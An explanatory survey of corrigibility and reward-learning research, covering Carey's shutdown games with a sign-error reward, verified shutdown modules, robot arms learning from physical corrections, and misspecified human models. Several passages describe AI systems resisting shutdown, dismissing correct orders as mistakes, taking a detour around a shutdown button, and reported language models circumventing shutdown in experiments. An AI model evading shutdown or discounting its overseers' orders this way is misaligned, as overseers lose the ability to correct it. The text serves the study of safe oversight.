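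The test detects missing features best when many are missing. A robot with only one of the ten features can explain an order only if the action scores highest or lowest on that feature, so it would have followed only about two of the first ten orders, and it fails. With nine features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so the robot passes despite the missing feature. This does little harm, because nine features are enough to do much better than blind obedience. The test is less useful when there are only two actions, because any feature on which they differ can explain either order. A robot that only ever chooses between carrying on and shutting down would pass with nearly all of the person's concerns missing from its model.

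The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a different sign of trouble, how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that people consistently control varies little. If a feature varies widely, the demonstrations may not have shown the robot what to do about it, so the robot names the feature in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's reward functions better than random questions or passive data collection did. But the robot can measure variation only in features it already has, so the method helps with poorly demonstrated features and does not find ones missing from the model.

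Carey objected that the burn-in test can't detect some errors at all. Carey's main example is a shutdown game in which the AI's reward function has a sign error, but the same problem arises in a simpler case. A person repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, and always orders the better one. The AI mistakes the two for a single action, and does the worse one whenever it decides to perform that action. During the burn-in, the person's orders always match the AI's predictions, because the AI sees them all as orders for the one action it knows about. The AI passes with a perfect score and performs the worse action from then on.

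The test fails because the AI compares its predictions with the orders as it understands them, and the same misunderstanding affects both. Extra features would not help, because the AI would assign the same values to both actions. Carey notes that if shutting down is the better action, the AI could ignore every order to shut down and never detect a problem with its model.

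## A shutdown game in which the AI's reward function has a sign error

People want a shutdown button for the times when an AI is already ignoring their other instructions. Carey used a series of small games to examine whether the button would still work if a programming error in the AI's reward function caused the problem. In these games, as in Milli and colleagues' simulation, a person gives orders and the AI decides whether to follow them.

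### The safe path and the risky path

In the basic game, the AI takes either a safe path, worth 1 to the person, or a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ. The preference parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky path is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person orders one of the paths, and then the AI chooses which one to take.

With probability 0.9, the AI has the correct formula. With probability 0.1, its formula has a plus sign instead of a minus, so it values the risky path at 2 + 52θ. The AI starts with the right probabilities for θ, but it doesn't know that its formula could be wrong. It also assumes that the person picks at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise orders the better path.

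An AI with the correct formula does well. It infers that θ is almost certainly 1 if the person orders the safe path and almost certainly 0 if they order the risky path, and it obeys in both cases. An AI with the faulty formula takes the risky path whatever the person orders. Half the time θ is 1, so the person loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games add at most 1.9 to the average. The person therefore loses on average, and even with the best possible orders they average −1.05 per game.

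### Why uncertainty about θ does not help

The faulty AI is as unsure about θ as the sound one. But under its reward function, the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, and the safe path is worth 1. The risky path looks better for both values of θ, so nothing the AI could learn about θ would change its choice. The AI in the off-switch game deferred because it was unsure whether its plan was good, but this AI believes its plan is good whichever value θ has.

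The faulty AI also treats the person's order as a random slip. When θ is 1, the person orders the safe path, but under the AI's formula no rational person would ever give that order. A slip is equally likely for both values of θ, so the AI stays at even odds and expects the risky path to be worth 28. The person is about to lose 50, and repeating the order would not prevent this.

A small doubt about the formula would have prevented this. Suppose the faulty AI gave the minus sign a probability of 10% and thought that people order the wrong path 0.5% of the time. An order to take the safe path would then be a rare mistake if the sign is plus, but almost certain if the sign is minus and θ is 1. A single order would raise the AI's probability for that combination from 5% to 91%, and it would take the safe path. Even a 1% doubt about the sign would be enough. The AI ignores the person because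 the correct formula is missing from its hypothesis space, just as chocolate was missing in the ice cream example.

Designers could add this particular doubt if they thought of it. Carey objects that to be safe in general, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Real systems will rely on many heuristics and approximations, any of which could be wrong. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as the sign error, and that a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much the AI values later rewards, could cause related problems.

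### Four attempts to repair the game

Carey first adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path. If the AI sets out on that path, the person can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty AI expects 2 or more from carrying on, so it disobeys the order, and the person still loses on average.

The designers can instead hard-code the AI to shut down whenever the person orders it to, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe path at the start, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. The person gets 1 with the sound AI and 0 with the faulty AI, for an average of 0.9. A person who also let the AI take the risky path when θ is 0 would average 1.45.

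Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown button fails if the AI can avoid the place where the button works. In the next version of the game, a detour goes around the button and joins the risky path beyond it. The faulty AI would have to obey a shutdown order, and it considers it very unlikely, but possible, that the person would give one by mistake. Because the detour has no penalty, even this small risk is enough for the AI to take it, and the game becomes a losing one again.

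The designers could try rewarding the AI for shutting down. Carey sets this reward at 100, although the person places no value on a shutdown. The faulty AI now shuts down, but so does the sound one, because 100 is far more than it could get by being useful. The person ends up with 0. A smaller reward would not solve the problem. Below 2, the faulty AI would still prefer the risky path, and above 2, the sound AI would still prefer to shut down.

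A subtler scheme, based on Stuart Armstrong's principle of utility indifference, rewards the AI for shutting down with exactly what it would have expected to gain by carrying on, so it should neither seek the button nor avoid it. Carey calculates this reward when the AI reaches the button, so it leaves out anything the AI gains or loses by taking the detour. If the faulty AI would lose 0.01 by taking the detour, it goes past the button and the person can shut it down. If it would gain 0.01, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour, and the person loses 50 whenever θ is 1.

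Including the detour in the compensating reward would make the AI exactly indifferent, but then its reward function would no longer determine what it does. The designers could let the person break the tie. But the AI would be indifferent whenever it could shut down, so it would defer to the person every time, and giving it any autonomy would serve little purpose. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

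### The conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what it would take for an AI to accept correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives their broad version. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Carey uses four narrower conditions, and each of them fails in at least one version of the game:

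| A corrigible AI should... | Version of the game that breaks the condition |
|---|---|
| have an incentive to shut down when the person presses the button | A button that the AI is free to ignore |
| have no incentive to prevent the person from pressing the button | Hard-coded shutdown with a free detour; utility indifference with a detour that pays slightly |
| have no incentive to press the button itself | A reward of 100 for shutting down |
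| create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | Hard-coded shutdown with a free detour; utility indifference with a detour that pays slightly |

No version of the game contains a second agent, but the last condition still fails. The detour can also represent the AI changing itself, such as by removing the parts that would carry out a shutdown. An AI that would remove these parts from itself has no reason to build them into another agent.

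### A small verified shutdown module

Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should not depend on the rest of the system being correct. Some part of the AI has to work, but it could be a module small and simple enough for engineers to verify its code rigorously. Carey sets three requirements for an AI with such a module:

- The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the AI's actions.
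- The AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The AI has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three requirements should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the set of actions is wrong. The hard-coded AI in Carey's game meets the first requirement but fails the second if it can take a detour. Verifying the module's code would not prevent this, because the code works correctly but the AI never goes where it applies. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system that meets all three requirements as an assistance game, but does not construct one. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing the result, also concludes that an AI needs additional lines of defence even if it learns its utility function.

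Gleave replied that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. As far as Gleave knew, the researchers who proposed the assistance game never believed that it made an AI corrigible under the errors Carey introduced. Their off-switch paper supports this, since it left misspecified models to future work. Carey's games break the off-switch theorem's assumption that the AI has the right posterior, so they don't contradict the theorem. But they show that it offers no protection against the kind of error for which people most want an off switch.

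### When the AI's model is right but the situation is harder

Freedman and Gleave kept the AI's reward function correct but relaxed the off-switch game's assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free. In their conditional off-switch game, the AI can propose a plan, such as "suggest A, and if you refuse, skip a turn and suggest B". Each plan counts as a single action, so a game of many rounds becomes a one-round game with more complicated actions. The AI can also skip a turn without shutting off, and the person cannot force it to shut off.

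The earlier 100-round example, where letting the person say "wait" made the AI accept shutdown again, is one such game. People are more likely to misjudge a plan with many steps than a single action, so the AI has more reason to disregard their orders about long plans.

Asking about each small step instead reduces the mistakes, but every question takes the person's time and attention. In the off-switch game, an AI that was 90% sure of its plan gained only 1 by asking, so it acts without asking if the burden of a question outweighs that gain. Freedman and Gleave were not sure whether to call this incorrigible, since the AI would still shut off if told to. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and warned against assuming that results from simple games will carry over to real systems.

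Benavoli and colleagues also found that, in their version of the game, an AI with no uncertainty about the person's utility never defers if communication carries any penalty, even when the person is rational. In 1,000 simulations, an AI estimated a person's utility from 30 noisy preferences. An AI that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while three methods that represented uncertainty, at least approximately, sometimes did. The analysis assumes that the AI and the person share a prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. In Carey's game, representing uncertainty about θ would not have helped, because the error was in the formula.

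With several AIs, the effect of human mistakes can be harder to predict. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports cases with two robots in which a robot became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less rational.

An AI may have good reason not to ask even when the person never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

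| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This averages 1 per game. The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The person then approves modern code only on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average across both versions. This policy averages 1.75 per game.

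Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI ask less often, though either change might seem likely to make it ask more. They assume a single round in which the person is rational, the person and the AI have the same rewards, asking doesn't reduce those rewards, and both sides know the structure of the game. Nothing in the AI's model is wrong, and the person benefits when it doesn't ask, so a person who sees an AI act without asking can't tell from that alone whether something has gone wrong.

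Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, restates the conditions under which uncertainty leads an AI to defer. The AI's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, it must treat the person's interventions as reasonably reliable evidence about that objective, and it must have no other source of the same information. Without the third condition, the problem of fully updated deference arises. Carey's faulty AI is uncertain about θ but fails the second condition, because it treats a correct order as a mistake. Clark conjectures that AIs will usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges that other researchers expect training to make AIs corrigible and that the question is still open.

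### Building deference in

Some recent work follows Carey in making deference independent of what the AI believes about the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate rewards. In descending order of weight, they are for waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The AI gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain from the task can make up for failing to wait.

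In a single round, this AI always waits, whatever it believes about the person's preferences. Even with a sign error in its task reward, it would stop when the button is pressed, as long as the designers set the weights to allow for a reward as large as 54. But a sign error in the reward for waiting would reward the AI for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that if every reward is approximately right, the AI rarely breaks the rules, and the limit on how often it does so rises in proportion to the error. A sign error in the reward for waiting is so large that this limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

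Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to AIs that create copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit all five rewards. The conditions of that theorem can hold only if the AI values a reward one round later at less than a ninth of the same reward now, which would make it extremely short-sighted. To show that the person also benefits, Nayebi assumes that the person presses the switch whenever they expect the AI's action to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every AI that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

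*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why an AI might not learn to obey a shutdown command from preference data. Whether a person prefers the AI to be on or off depends on which they have just ordered. If the data leave out the order, the AI learns whichever preference was more common. An AI trained mostly on cases where people wanted it to stay on would then resist shutdown even when they wanted it off.

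They propose building obedience into the AI and having it learn only how much the person values the task. A fixed bonus for obeying would have to exceed anything the AI could gain by disobeying, which in Carey's game means more than 54. With three such tasks it would have to exceed 162, and no fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the AI could not choose between them. They therefore have the AI compare actions on obedience first and use the task's value only to break ties. This would make Carey's faulty AI obey at the button. But in their game the person gives the order before the AI acts, so the solution does not cover an AI that takes a detour to avoid receiving an order.

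Thorstad argues that the case for expecting shutdown to be difficult depends on assumptions that still need support, and that the technical solutions make AI systems perform worse. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

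Much of that resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions, which people can reword. Clearer wording would not help with Carey's faulty AI, because the AI already knows what the person ordered and considers the order a mistake.

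## Physical corrections to a robot arm that the robot cannot explain

Carey's faulty AI could tell which path the person had ordered, but a robot whose arm is pushed has to work out what the push was for. This is difficult because one push changes many things at once. A person who turns the robot's wrist to level a tilted cup will probably also lower the arm a little. If the robot's hypothesis space includes distance to the table but not the angle of the cup, it may conclude that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

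Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed a way for a robot to detect pushes it cannot explain, and tested it with people and a physical robot arm (*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, 2018). They later extended the method to full demonstrations of a task (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020).

### How a push changes the weights

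The robot scores a planned movement by its features, such as the arm's total distance from the table along the way. The preference parameter θ is again a list of weights, but here they are costs, so the robot plans the movement with the lowest weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wants. The usual method then updates the weights:

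new θ = old θ − α [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the step size. If the bent path runs closer to the table, the robot increases the penalty for distance from the table and stays lower for the rest of the task.

Under this rule, the robot attributes every push to the features it knows. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, the robot knows only about distance to the table, and a person keeps pushing its arm to hold a mug upright. The robot learns a preference about the table that the person does not have, and its path starts to oscillate. Keeping probabilities for many different weights would not solve this, since none of the weights describes what the person wants.

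### Estimating β from wasted effort

Researchers usually fix the inverse temperature β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with θ. The best-fitting β is high if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and low if none does. A low β treats the behaviour as close to random, so the robot learns little about θ from it. The robot also has to fix the overall size of the weights, since otherwise larger weights could offset a smaller β, as in the tea and coffee example.

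For demonstrations, the robot can do this calculation afterwards, on a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β. That is too slow for a push, which the robot must respond to while the person is still holding the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

1. The robot bends its path in the direction of the push u and calculates the features of the bent path.
2. It finds u\*, the smallest push that would have produced the same values of the features it knows.
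3. It estimates β as k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort.
4. It converts this estimate into a probability p that its features explain the push, and multiplies the usual change in the weights by p.

This assumes that people don't waste effort. Suppose, in a simplified case with two dimensions and λ = 1, that a person spends 3 units of force turning the wrist and 1 unit lowering the arm. The robot's model includes only distance to the table, so the smallest push with the same effect on that distance is 1 unit downwards. The squared efforts of the actual and smallest pushes are 10 and 1, which gives a β of 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the person had pushed down with 1 unit and accidentally turned the wrist with 0.2, the squared efforts would be 1.04 and 1, and β would be 25.

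These numbers mean little on their own because they depend on λ. To calibrate them, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the height of an arm carrying a cup, its distance from their body, or the angle of the cup. The researchers knew what each push was meant to correct, so they could compare the estimates with and without that feature in the robot's model. The estimates were close to zero when the model lacked the feature, and were significantly higher (p = 0.0017) and varied more when it included the feature. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known features noticeably, so the usual rule would have learned from them.

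Suppose estimates as low as 0.11 are nine times as common when the robot lacks the feature as when it has it. Starting from even odds, the robot assigns a 10% probability to being able to explain the push, and changes its weights by about a tenth of the usual amount. The full rule also accounts for how far the features moved. The effect is similar to using a low learning rate, as safe Bayesian methods do.

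### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then tested the method on a robot that learned as people pushed it. Twelve new participants, ten with a technical background, each used both the usual rule and the new one without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The 2 by 2 design therefore tested both learning rules on corrections to features the model included and to features it lacked.

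Before each task, participants watched the robot's faulty movement and then the movement they should teach it, so that everyone was aiming for the same result. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, participants were also supposed to correct any unwanted changes their pushes caused. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's movement and those of the desired one. They also measured how far the weights travelled during learning, since a long path suggests that the robot kept revising what it had learned.

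| Result of estimating β instead of fixing it | Robot lacks the feature | Robot has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046) on questions such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. Their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted and whether it understood them did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.348 and p = 0.46). This makes sense because the new method reduces the side effects of a misunderstood push but cannot teach the robot a preference it cannot represent.

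### When a known feature explains the wrong preference

The method can fail if a feature in the robot's model happens to correlate with the one the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues found this in a separate test, where 12 people guided the arm through the whole task of moving a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

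When people tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not in the robot's model, the robot gave a low β to every hypothesis. The researchers then changed the starting position. Some participants took a route that avoided both the laptop and their body, and from one such demonstration the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Others took the shortest route around their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot still gave a low β for these demonstrations. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it favored the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people were actually avoiding the laptop.

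The robot can also have low confidence when its features are right. Under its model, the best way to keep a cup close to the table is to lower it immediately and then slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot's model treated as noise. The robot could not clearly identify the preference from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β does not distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people act.

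Adding features, as Milli and colleagues recommend, makes misspecification harder to detect, because some wrong hypothesis is more likely to fit any one push. Bobu and colleagues expect that it takes many varied examples to rule out all the wrong hypotheses.

### What to do with an inexplicable push

A robot that estimates a low β keeps its old beliefs. This protects it from learning something false, but the person may have been trying to change those beliefs. If the robot is carrying a cup too high and has no feature for height, it will give way while the person pushes down and then plan nearly the same movement as before. The person has to hold the arm in place or push again.

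In one respect this is deliberate explaining away, since the robot treats the push as if it were noise. Unlike in the ice cream example, however, designers can use the low β as a warning about the robot's model. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) lists three possible responses. The robot can stop and ask for clarification, which suits tasks where a misunderstanding would be serious. It can dismiss the push if it already knows the task and is only accommodating preferences where it can. Or it can learn in proportion to its confidence, as it did in the experiments.

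Only the first of these gives the correction a chance to work. The robot could also obey, as Milli and colleagues' robot does when it fails the burn-in test. Obeying would level the cup now, but the robot would not have learned to keep it level on the next trip. Asking has a similar limit if the robot cannot represent the answer. To apply the correction in new situations, the robot needs a new feature.

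### Teaching the robot a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot starts learning a missing feature when β falls below a threshold. It asks the person for "feature traces", which are movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards, several times and in different directions.

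A neural network then learns a function that falls steadily along each trace, with similar values at all the starting points and similar values at all the end points. A few traces provide a lot of data because every pair of positions on a trace is a comparison. Ten traces of 39 positions, the average length in one experiment, give more than 7,000 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it could not explain and updates the weight, so that the original correction has its intended effect.

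This method came closer to the true reward than a neural network that learned from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data, when an expert taught three tasks on a real arm. Twelve non-experts then taught three features in a simulator. On average, their features were less accurate than the expert's, but much closer to the expert's accuracy than to an untrained network's. However, all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away because its movements are uncomfortable may not know how to demonstrate comfort. The network also had trouble with correlations in the raw data, so the researchers trained it on only positions or only orientations.

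Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) proposed an alternative that combines all three kinds of feedback. In tests with a real arm and a simulated teacher, its method outperformed the feature-trace method when one or more features were missing, even though the teacher gave the feature-trace method ten traces for each missing feature.

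### Making the correction less ambiguous

Feature traces can still leave the robot unsure what the person means. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person instead rearranges objects in a virtual scene until the robot's unchanged movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can rule out the cup as the reason for the correction.

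In a test with a laptop and a cup side by side, when the arm moved, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved instead, a model with hand-designed inputs for the relations between the arm and the objects learned roughly the right feature. Two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original feature-trace method failed. The researchers produced all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would edit a scene.

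Words can also make a push clearer. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a robot that learned from pushes alone had an average error of 0.102 in its estimated weights, and adding language reduced this to 0.044. The error was about the same (0.043) when the update left out the push, but the task was simple and the language model's prompt still described the push.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that changes its features in response to spoken corrections. A language model checks whether the existing features capture what the person said and, if not, writes code for a new one. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot might add a feature for distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In a simple grid world, a method that could only add features scored a perfect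 1.00 when the task required only additions, but 0.59 when the task required broadening an existing feature. Because the robot now relies on the language model to detect missing features, it adds nothing if the model misclassifies the existing ones as sufficient.

### Learning from when people intervene

The timing of a correction is also evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned, though not necessarily the best possible, and that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse just before the person intervened.

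The comparison between corrected and planned movements was especially useful for inferring the person's goal. The decline before a correction was better for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. A model that used both did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. But Wang and Fitzgerald did not use what the models learned to control a robot, so the study does not show whether people would have needed to correct it less. Their features also described only the arm's movement relative to possible goals, so a correction to the angle of a cup would still have been hard to interpret.

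### Asking about neglected features

A robot may have the right feature but learn little about it because the person was concentrating on something else. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, and each feature has its own β. When a feature's β is near zero, any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot cannot tell whether the person was indifferent or distracted.

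In one study, 12 people gave a real robot arm further demonstrations. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved its performance by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best movements. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed people what it had learned so far. These effects are small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

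*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaced the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better. Before it starts, it discards its conclusions about the neglected features, keeps its beliefs about the well-taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Otherwise, it would use its first questions to undo false conclusions. In simulation, this improved performance over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions, and by up to 30.8%.

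In a study with 12 people, the reset beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on each helped the robot learn the reward, and they helped more together. But in simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined if the person kept focusing on that feature alone, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. Like the earlier method, this one cannot find features missing from the robot's model.

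## How small an error in the human model can spoil the inferred preferences

Most of the robot arms went wrong because their models lacked a feature. An AI with every relevant feature still needs a human model, and no human model is exact. An inexact model can predict behaviour well and still get the preferences wrong, like Steinhardt's model of drink sales.

### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

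Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may value smoking, or may be addicted and wish to stop. Both accounts predict twenty cigarettes tomorrow, so a longer record of the smoker's habits can't show which is correct. But the right way to help under one account is the opposite of the right way under the other. An AI that has settled on the first account would keep buying cigarettes, and if the smoker asked it to stop, it could dismiss the request as a passing mood.

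Steinhardt and Evans argue that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is prone to this kind of mistake because the data only test its predictions of actions. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, it may infer that they like resetting them.

In a simulated example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. An AI has to infer how much she values finishing. One version of the AI assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting this AI is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work after all, the AI attributes the whole record to noise and returns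 to roughly its original estimate. Another version allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Long-term goals make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. An AI that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. An AI that models the goal could predict all of them, but small errors elsewhere in its model might erase that advantage. Suppose the first AI gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, while the second gives the correct action a probability of 94% every day. Over the 100 days, the person's actions are 1.8 times as probable under the first model. After ten such projects, an AI that started with even odds would favour the wrong explanation by about 350 to 1.

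One objection is that real behaviour has more detail, such as study habits that show someone is preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but point out that a model of the underlying structure doesn't always predict better. For a long time, language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical trees, even though sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory. The available data may also be the wrong kind, since internet companies mostly have short snapshots of many people and few records of one person's plans from start to finish.

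### Simplicity does not separate preferences from irrationality

An AI could try to learn the human model and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine both, because any preferences fit any behaviour under some human model. They then ask whether it would help to favour simpler explanations, where the simplest is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any that fit:

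- The person wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever they wanted.
- The person is perfectly rational, and at every moment wants to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person always picks the worst option, and at every moment wants to do anything except what they are doing.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a little extra code. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible explanation longer, partly because people in different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and even individuals change their minds about it. They leave the claim about length as a conjecture.

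Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the preferences in the sensible explanation and assume that the person acts against these reversed preferences, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the length of the program hardly changes. An AI that adopted the reversed explanation would take an order to stop as a sign that the person would be better off if it continued.

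A small difference in length could still matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the shorter one. But the proof does not show which explanation is shorter, and observing more behaviour would not change the odds, since both explanations fit it perfectly.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. It also assumes that the person's choices are deterministic and that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation could not help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

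### A small error in the worst place

Designers usually supply the noisily rational model, which is only approximately right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true θ and the AI's maximum-likelihood estimate.

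The negative result covers any task with a continuous range of actions. For any set of recorded actions, and any limit on the human model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but whose preferences the AI gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred preference parameters, θ, is more than half of the largest possible.

In one version of the example, each action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The real person has θ near 0 and behaves as the AI's model predicts, except that they are a billion times as likely as predicted to choose a number within a tiny interval around 0.99. The AI sees a single choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1, so its estimate is off by almost the whole range.

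If the interval is a trillionth as wide as the range, the person chooses a number inside it only about once in 1,700 choices. The model is almost exactly right about the person, but the one recorded choice fell inside the interval, where the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions, which need not be typical of the person.

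### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues also found conditions that limit the damage:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions for someone with the true θ, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.04, or an error in θ of about 0.2.

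The reason is easiest to see with plenty of data. With the true θ, the AI's model fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by D per observation. No value of θ can fit better than a perfect model, so the AI's best-fitting θ fits better than the true one by at most D per observation. If the fit falls off steeply on both sides of its peak, the true θ must be close to the inferred one.

This requires the fit to have a single peak, a condition called log-concavity. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. But the condition can fail even in a simple task. In their three-by-three grid example, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

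The theorem also assumes that only one value of θ fits best. This excludes the AI that expected vanilla lovers and chocolate lovers to make identical requests, and the smoker, whose behaviour fits two explanations equally well. In both cases the fit is flat between the explanations, so c is zero and the theorem gives no limit on the error.

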